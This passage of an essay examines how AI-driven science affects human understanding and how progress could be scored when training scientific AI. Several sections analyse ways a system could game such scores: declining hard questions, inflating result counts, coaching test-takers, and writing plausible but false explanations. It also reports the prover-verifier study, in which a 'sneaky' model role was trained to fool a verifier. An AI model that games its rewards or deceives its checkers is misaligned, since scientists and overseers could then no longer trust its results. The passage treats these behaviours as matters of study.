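The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people explain results one at a time. Someone who works out why a layout suits one gravitational-wave detector has partly explained dozens of detectors. AI can also help explain results, as it did with Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof. People could then learn an explanation, which usually takes much less time than discovering one. But they would have to check that the explanation was right, and the time they have for learning would still not double every year.

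A large backlog is a problem for the claim that results promote progress even when nobody understands them. Most of the 31,000 results in the example would never have helped anyone understand anything. A supporter of the understanding account could say that each result at least made understanding possible, but the results compete for the same few readers, so another thousand might not increase what people eventually understand.

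### Has science always lost understanding?

One reply is that science has long done very well even though scientists often don't fully understand what they rely on. Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does.

Heidari and Mohseni answer that when scientists stopped understanding part of their work in the past, someone else still understood it. When physicists stopped building their own instruments, toolmakers still knew how the instruments worked, and anyone could ask them. Earlier tools also performed only single steps and people judged the results, whereas AI can carry out a whole project, including the checks that would have exposed its mistakes. They point out that even in the proof of the four-colour theorem, people devised the overall strategy and understood the program that checked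 the cases.

This is mostly right, but people didn't always pass their understanding on. When NASA engineers wanted to learn from the F-1, the engine that launched the Apollo missions, they found that the drawings left out many adjustments the original builders had made by hand. In 2013 they had to take old engines apart to see how the builders had done it. They succeeded because the engines still existed and because they were trained engineers. So a community can recover from losing some understanding if it keeps the skills to work things out again. Heidari and Mohseni think AI could erode those skills.

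The reply and the answer both concern understanding that people once had. Nobody has lost an understanding of the strange detectors, because nobody ever understood them. If physicists keep their present skills and gain fifty designs they can't explain, they understand as much as before, but a smaller share of what they could use. The comparison with statistical software is therefore a better guide to what happens to scientists' skills than to whether they will understand new results.

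### Results no human could ever grasp

Time and training wouldn't help people understand a result that is beyond human minds altogether. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that larger AI models will explore ideas that human reasoning can't reach because they are too intricate or too alien to our intuitions. There is much better evidence for results that are too intricate than for results that are too alien.

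Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that a short theorem may have only enormously long proofs. For any sound set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, we can write the sentence "This sentence has no proof from these axioms with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If it had such a proof, it would be false, and sound axioms can't prove anything false. So the sentence is true. The axioms can also prove it, by checking every shorter string of symbols and showing that none is a proof. But any proof from these axioms must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

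Nobody could read that proof, but we saw in a few lines why the sentence is true by reasoning about the axioms from outside the system. So the length of a theorem's shortest proof in one system doesn't determine whether people can understand the theorem. An AI system's proof may be too long to read only because it lacks an idea that would shorten it.

Some results may have no underlying idea for people to find. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of these positions the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. Strong players can see no plan in most of a sequence like this. The win may depend on a vast number of details with no pattern that sums them up. If so, a more powerful mind could check the moves faster than we can, but it would have no deeper explanation of them.

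A result would really be out of reach if some other mind could grasp its explanation but no human could. Animal minds seem to have limits of this kind. A rat can learn to turn left at every second junction in a maze, but apparently not at every prime-numbered one, even with more practice. It would be surprising if human minds had no such limits. Carter adds that AI systems may build new concepts on top of one another as they share research, so that their concepts move further from ours with each step.

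But people, unlike rats, can write things down, invent notation, and split a problem among specialists. Concepts that nobody could have followed in Newton's day are now in undergraduate textbooks. The chess network's deeper layers don't show that its concepts are beyond us, because Lomasov and colleagues compared those layers with concepts that players already have. In the other study, grandmasters learned concepts that were new to them.

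Past success in explaining AI results is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because people tend to explain the easiest results first, and Schut and colleagues removed the hardest concepts before their test. If people could never understand a tenth of all AI results, the record so far might look much as it does now, with some striking successes and a growing number of results that nobody has explained yet.

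People could also partly understand a result they could never fully grasp. The simplified neutron-star detector is less sensitive than the original but works on many of the same principles, and physicists can reason about it. A theory of ageing with 10,000 interacting causes might be too complex to hold in mind, but a version with the twelve most important causes might still explain most of what happens to people. On Dellsén's account, the simpler version would be progress in understanding, and the full theory would have promoted it. A result would bring no such progress only if every simplification people could follow left out what made it work, and nobody has yet shown that any scientific result is like that.

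## What an AI system for science should optimize

The physicists gave up half of the neutron-star detector's sensitivity to make it simple enough to explain. Whether that was a good trade depends on what they wanted from the search. People who build AI systems for science face a similar choice earlier, when they decide what to reward. They train a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher, so an account of progress can guide training only if someone turns it into a score.

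A system may also raise its score in ways its designers never wanted. So for each account, we need to ask how to measure progress and how a system could score well without making progress.

### Turning each account into a score

On the truthlikeness account, the system should bring accepted answers closer to the truth. Nobody can measure the distance to an unknown truth, so in practice people would have to score predictions they can check later. If the score were the average error, a system could improve it by declining to answer hard questions. Fixing the questions in advance prevents this, but the score can still cover only questions whose answers people can check fairly soon. A system trained this way might become excellent at forecasting next week's weather without getting any better at projecting the climate of 2100.

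The knowledge account suggests counting verified results, but such a count is easy to inflate. A system could search millions of pairs of statistics for correlations, or split one theorem into a hundred small ones, each with its own machine-checked proof. It could also get right answers without using the evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) proposes a test for this. Suppose a system has to use a table of measurements to identify the type of cell in which a gene is most active. The testers run it again on three edited tables: one that supports the same answer, one that supports a different answer, and one with too little information to support any answer. A system that gives the same answer every time is probably relying on memory. It may have been right about the original table, but researchers shouldn't trust it to interpret data from a new experiment.

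For the problem-solving account, we could give each open problem a weight and add up the weights of those the system solves. Scientists would have to supply the weights, and they may not know what their own judgements are based on. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe a project in which more than a hundred research group leaders helped to judge how interesting AI-generated research ideas were. The project now has over 4,000 rated ideas, but Krenn's team still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. A system could still learn to predict the ratings and optimize for them, but it would then favor ideas that appeal to scientists in a short description, which may not be the ones that turn out to matter.

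Weights can also go out of date. A system rewarded for proving the Riemann hypothesis earns the full weight even if its proof doesn't bring the new ideas mathematicians had hoped for.

We could measure scientists' abilities by giving them a set of tasks and seeing whether they do better than a year ago. The result depends heavily on whether they may use the AI system during the test. Biologists who have stopped practising other ways of finding protein shapes might do better than before with AlphaFold but worse without it. A developer who reports only the assisted score has a reason to make people dependent on the product, but the unassisted score alone would not count what AlphaFold does best. Reporting both would be better because people could see when a gain in one comes with a loss in the other.

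If the aim is human understanding, the system's score has to depend on what people can do after they hear an explanation. Asking them whether they understand is the easiest measure, but people often misjudge how much they understand, and a system could raise its score with simple, confident explanations that are false.

### Testing what people understand

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues (2024) propose a test with three kinds of question. What-questions ask for facts, such as the stiffness of a spring, why-questions ask for an explanation, and what-if questions ask how things would be under other conditions. They treat understanding as a matter of degree, so someone who can answer only the easier kinds still understands something.

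Some what-if questions change a quantity already in the model, such as the spring's stiffness. Others introduce something outside it, such as the spring breaking. The second kind helps test the owner of the sealed pendulum box, because her box has no input for a string that stretches as the pendulum swings. Someone who knows why length matters could at least say whether each swing would take more or less time. Barman and colleagues want the test to work for people alone, for machines, and for people aided by machines, so it does not settle whether she may use the box.

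Krenn and colleagues proposed earlier that an AI system has gained scientific understanding if it can pass it on to a human expert. In their test, a referee questions the system and its human student separately, and the system passes if the referee can't tell whose explanations are better. Barman and colleagues object that a system that teaches well could fail because of a poor student, and that a system that understands nothing could pass with a student who is equally wrong. They would test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and test the system separately.

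The before-and-after version makes a better reward because it measures what people gain. If a biologist answers 8 questions out of 20 before the lesson and 14 after it, the system scores six points. It could still score points too easily by coaching people for the likely questions, choosing students who know very little, or explaining only its easiest results. And if a result is new, perhaps nobody knows the right answers yet. Barman and colleagues suggest that scientists list what-if questions that are still open and mark the answers once experiments have settled them. That is a sensible way to assess a system, but too slow for training one, which may take many thousands of scored attempts. Krenn and Champion acknowledge that the teaching test doesn't scale either, and they would like an approximation of understanding that a computer can calculate.

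One attempt at such an approximation, *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses AI systems as examiners. It gives AI agents 26 research problems from six fields, including astrophysics and neuroscience. The agent starts from a puzzling observation, runs experiments in a simulator, and submits a mechanism that might explain the findings, both in words and as a program that makes predictions about new data. Two AI judges then decide which of 306 insights follow from the mechanisms. For a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, for example, they check whether the mechanism explains why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched.

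OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra scored 47.4% on prediction, close to the 48.8% scored by the mechanisms that human scientists had found. On insights it scored only 29.4%, while the human mechanisms scored 69.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 47.4% on prediction but scored 42.4% on insights, so a developer who looked only at the prediction scores could not have told the two systems apart.

The comparison with humans is less fair than the one between the two systems. Each agent had four hours and one graphics processor per problem, whereas the human mechanisms came from published research, and some of the questions were based on that same research. The judges were AI models, so they might derive insights from a mechanism that no person would find there.

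### Two research policies

The best way to run an AI system for science can depend on how progress is scored. Suppose a research institute must choose between two policies for its AI systems. Policy A rewards only verified results and produces 100 a year, of which people understand 5. Policy B also rewards explanations and produces 40 verified results a year, of which people understand 30. If all the results are equally important, policy A is better on the knowledge account and policy B is better on the understanding account.

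Someone who values both could give each verified result one point and each understood result a bonus of λ points. Policy A then scores 100 + 5λ and policy B scores 40 + 30λ. They tie at λ = 2.4, which makes an understood result worth 3.4 points in all. Policy B is therefore the better choice only for someone who thinks an understood result is worth more than 3.4 unexplained ones.

But people may explain some of the remaining results later. Suppose they explain the same share, *q*, under either policy. Policy A leaves 95 results unexplained at first, so people end up understanding 5 + 95*q* of its results. Policy B leaves 10 unexplained, so they end up understanding 30 + 10*q*.

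| Share explained later (*q*) | Understood under A | Understood under B | Bonus at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 30 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 14.5 | 31 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 24 | 32 | 7.5 |
| 29.4% | 32.9 | 32.9 | None: A wins at any bonus |
| 40% | 43 | 34 | None: A wins at any bonus |

If *q* is above about 29%, policy A is better even for someone who values only understanding. So two people who agree on what progress is could still disagree about which policy to fund, because they expect different values of *q*. There is too little evidence about explaining AI results afterwards to estimate *q*.

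Using the same *q* for both policies also favors A. To reach 29.4%, people would have to explain 28 more results under A but only 3 more under B. If they had time to explain only 10 more under either policy, they would understand 15 results under A and all 40 under B. However, the example treats every result as equally important, and one of A's extra 60 might be a vaccine.

I made up the figure of 40 for policy B, and a great deal depends on it.

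 If explanations cost the institute fewer than 60 results, policy B becomes much more attractive.

### What it costs to make answers easier to follow

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its work harder to understand. The best-known measurement of this effect comes from school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model at OpenAI to solve word problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and stranger. It solved each problem in several ways, and late in training its working was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct could do so reliably for solutions from before the training. They were slower and made more mistakes with the trained model's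 solutions, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried a different reward. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. The large model, the prover, had two roles. In the helpful role it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Over several rounds, the verifier got better at spotting wrong solutions. After training, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those from before training. The large model was far more accurate than before, but less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

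*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as about 60% and 80%, so the tax was roughly a quarter of the correct answers. If explanations reduced the imaginary institute's results by the same fraction, policy B would yield 75 results instead of 40. If 30 of those were still understood, the policies would tie at λ = 1.

The accuracy lost by making solutions easier to check may also be avoidable. Kim and Lee trained one model only to solve problems and another only to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and accuracy after rewriting was 56.9%. A single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%. Carter recommends a similar division of labour for science as a whole. He thinks breakthroughs may require some loss of legibility, and would rather build separate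 systems to explain discoveries than slow down the systems that make them.

However, the translator only has to reach the same answer as the solver, not give the solver's reasons. This is harmless in mathematics, because any valid argument is enough to prove a theorem. But if a network correctly predicts that a drug will work, a translator could write a plausible but false explanation of why, and the correct prediction would make people more likely to believe it. Kim and Lee also did no tests with people, and they used small models on easy problems.

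Other studies also suggest a trade-off between accuracy and legibility, but an uneven one. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), models trained only for correctness wrote the least readable reasoning, but the drop was just 2.1 points on a scale where another method averaged 94.1, and an AI model did the rating. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and checked whether it helped them solve the problem. More accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate of the 12 ranked eleventh at helping, but the third most accurate ranked first. So a more accurate model's reasoning isn't always less useful to readers, at least when the readers are other AI models.

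These studies all measure whether someone can check or use a piece of reasoning, which is less than understanding why the answer is right. An example from physics comes closer. Krenn and Champion report that Krenn's group used to need weeks to work out why a computer-designed quantum experiment worked. In 2021 the group introduced Theseus, an algorithm that represents experiments as simple graphs and removes every part that isn't needed. The physicists can usually understand its solutions at once. When it solved a problem about entangling particles that have two possible states, they saw the idea behind the solution and extended it to particles with more states. The extra work to make solutions readable was worthwhile there because it led to a result that nobody had asked the program to find. We don't know what Theseus missed by searching only for designs that fit its graphs.

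### More papers on fewer topics

Rewarding output also affects which subjects people study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of a 2026 Nature study of 41 million papers, found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. They also receive almost five times as many citations and start leading projects more than a year earlier. Scientists therefore have good career reasons to use AI, whatever its effect on science as a whole.

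To measure breadth, the researchers used a language model to map papers so that those on similar topics lay close together, then measured how widely samples of papers spread across the map. Samples of papers that used AI spread 4.63% less than samples of papers that didn't. Papers that cited the same AI study also cited one another 22% less often, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular topic without paying much attention to each other's work. Researchers used AI mainly on topics with plenty of data. A topic's funding and the influence of its earlier papers made almost no difference.

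A fall of less than 5% is small, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it. Most of their evidence concerns older kinds of machine learning. They also compared samples of scientists' work, so scientists who publish three times as much might cover a wider range of topics in total even if each sample is narrower. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, though this depended on how researchers used it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns of a "cognitive monoculture" among AI systems that choose their own questions, but says researchers still need to find out whether such systems favour certain kinds of ideas.

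Still, the finding about data matters for anyone designing a score. A system that earns a point for each verified result will favor subjects where results are easiest to verify, usually those with the most data. Rewarding understanding wouldn't solve the problem, because the system would then favor subjects where results are easiest to explain. The score could instead give less credit for each further result on the same topic. For example, if the credit for a topic were the square root of the number of results, 100 results on one topic would earn 10 points, while 25 on each of four topics would earn 20. But then someone has to decide where one topic ends and the next begins, and the system would gain by dividing topics as finely as possible.

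### Rules for delegating research

Heidari and Mohseni propose rules, rather than a score, for deciding which research tasks people may hand over to AI. They argue that scientists should delegate a task only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. They also argue that decisions about which questions matter, and what the findings mean for people, should stay with humans who are accountable for those decisions.

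The test allows different uses of AI depending on where the understanding comes from. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, understanding comes mostly from comparing the studies, so AI can find and screen them. In ethnography, researchers learn about people by spending time with them, so replacing the researcher with AI would change the method. The test is most permissive about checking finished work, such as tracing every quotation in a paper back to the original interview, but strict about interpretation, because a named author should answer for every conclusion.

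Nobody can see whether a researcher thought about the results before asking an AI system what they meant. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want to test people's understanding where scientists already test it, such as in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers. A researcher passes if they can defend the work without AI, no matter how much AI helped produce it.

They add four rules for results that people have verified but don't understand:

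- A paper that reports a result found by AI says whether any human can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on a result nobody understands says so.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining such results, and institutions give credit for it.
- Researchers start with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect what people should decide to do.

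Under the rule about reliance, each of the hundreds of papers that build on the Riemann hypothesis would for now have to state that it depends on a theorem whose proof nobody can fully explain. These labels would not make the papers less reliable. But without them, a result that nobody understands could be cited in one clearly written paper after another until readers assume it is well understood.

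Heidari and Mohseni also suggest that a field could use the gap between its verified and understood results as one sign of how dependent it is on AI. This is a reasonable use of the gap, but minimizing it would be a bad target. In the made-up example, policy A leaves a gap of 95 and policy B a gap of 10. An institute that produced only five results a year and explained them all would have no gap, but people would understand far less than under policy B.

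### The cost of slower cures

The most serious objection to these rules is that they could lead to more deaths. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and AI working alone would find a cure two years sooner than research that people can follow. Insisting on the slower research would result in 20,000 more deaths. Someone who values understanding may spend their own time on it, but asking patients to wait is much harder to justify.

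Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules don't stop doctors from using a treatment that AI has found, and wouldn't have ruled out ether or lithium. They add that using something nobody understands makes people less able to foresee and correct what goes wrong. In the extreme case, they think humanity's survival may depend on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on.

This answers the objection for treatments that already exist, but not for the research that finds them. If the quickest way to a cure is to let AI run and interpret the experiments without any human following the work, the first part of the test rules this out. Heidari and Mohseni allow an exception for urgent needs. Scientists may set understanding aside if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives make that decision democratically, the researchers disclose it, and explaining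 the results later is a priority. Humans must still choose the questions and decide what the answers mean.

It isn't clear how exceptional the stakes have to be. Many common diseases kill more than 10,000 people a year. If each of them qualifies, the exception covers much of medical research and the rule has little effect there. If they don't, the rule harms patients in ordinary cases. The democratic decision also takes time, and six months of deliberation about this disease would lead to 5,000 more deaths. Governments could reduce that delay by approving whole categories of research in advance.

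Understanding can also save lives. Suppose ten million people take a new drug, and it seriously harms one in a thousand of them, or 10,000 people, in a way that researchers would have foreseen if they had known how the drug worked. Even a funder who cared only about patients would therefore pay for some explanations. But such a funder would value understanding only as a means to health, and would stop paying for it as soon as the money could save more lives elsewhere.

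Heidari and Mohseni also hold that understanding is valuable in itself and that people need it to govern themselves. They say these values justify spending money on explanations instead of new treatments, but they don't say how much. It is hard to believe that the intrinsic value of understanding could justify much delay in treating a fatal disease. In pure mathematics, hardly anyone suffers if a theorem arrives two years later, so even a modest intrinsic value could justify the wait. The right bonus for an understood result may therefore be much higher in number theory than in cancer research, even if understanding is equally valuable in both.

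### The case for autonomous AI scientists

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, would give AI a much larger part of the research. They think discovery is increasingly limited by how fast people can process information and form and test hypotheses. In the systems they envision, one AI agent proposes models, another looks for flaws, another tests predictions against data, and another coordinates the rest. Such a team could examine far more possible theories than people could. Several of the researchers helped build a prototype called Denario. They asked it to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of "ghosts", which would make the theories unstable, and it found them on its own.

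Jimenez and colleagues support autonomous research, but they also write, "We do science in order to understand nature." They worry that people will produce papers they don't understand, and that AI systems trained on the same material will all choose the same methods. They largely share Heidari and Mohseni's aim but differ about how to pursue it. Heidari and Mohseni make understanding a condition for handing over a task, while Jimenez and colleagues would hand over more of the work and change the institutions around it. They want papers to come with code that others can rerun, a logged human decision before AI starts any physical experiment, funding for unusual methods, and promotions based on depth instead of the number of papers. People's job would then be to explain what the machines discover in terms that other people can understand. In the made-up example, this is like choosing policy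 A and spending money to raise *q*.

They also expect people to keep doing the most creative work. They think AI is superb at extending and combining existing ideas, while the best human scientists ask questions nobody had thought of and invent new ways of describing a subject. This division of labor was plausible in June 2026, but it looks less secure after the Riemann proof, which Claude mostly led. Heidari and Mohseni's argument doesn't depend on the division, because they assume from the start that AI is better than people at the core tasks of science.

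Jimenez and colleagues raise a more immediate difficulty for their own position. If AI makes expertise less worth acquiring, fewer people will acquire it, and society may lose the knowledge that deeper progress requires. It would also have fewer experts to explain the AI systems' results. If an institute chose policy A and relied on later explanations, *q* could fall as unexplained results accumulated, unless the institute kept training people whose work its AI systems could already do.
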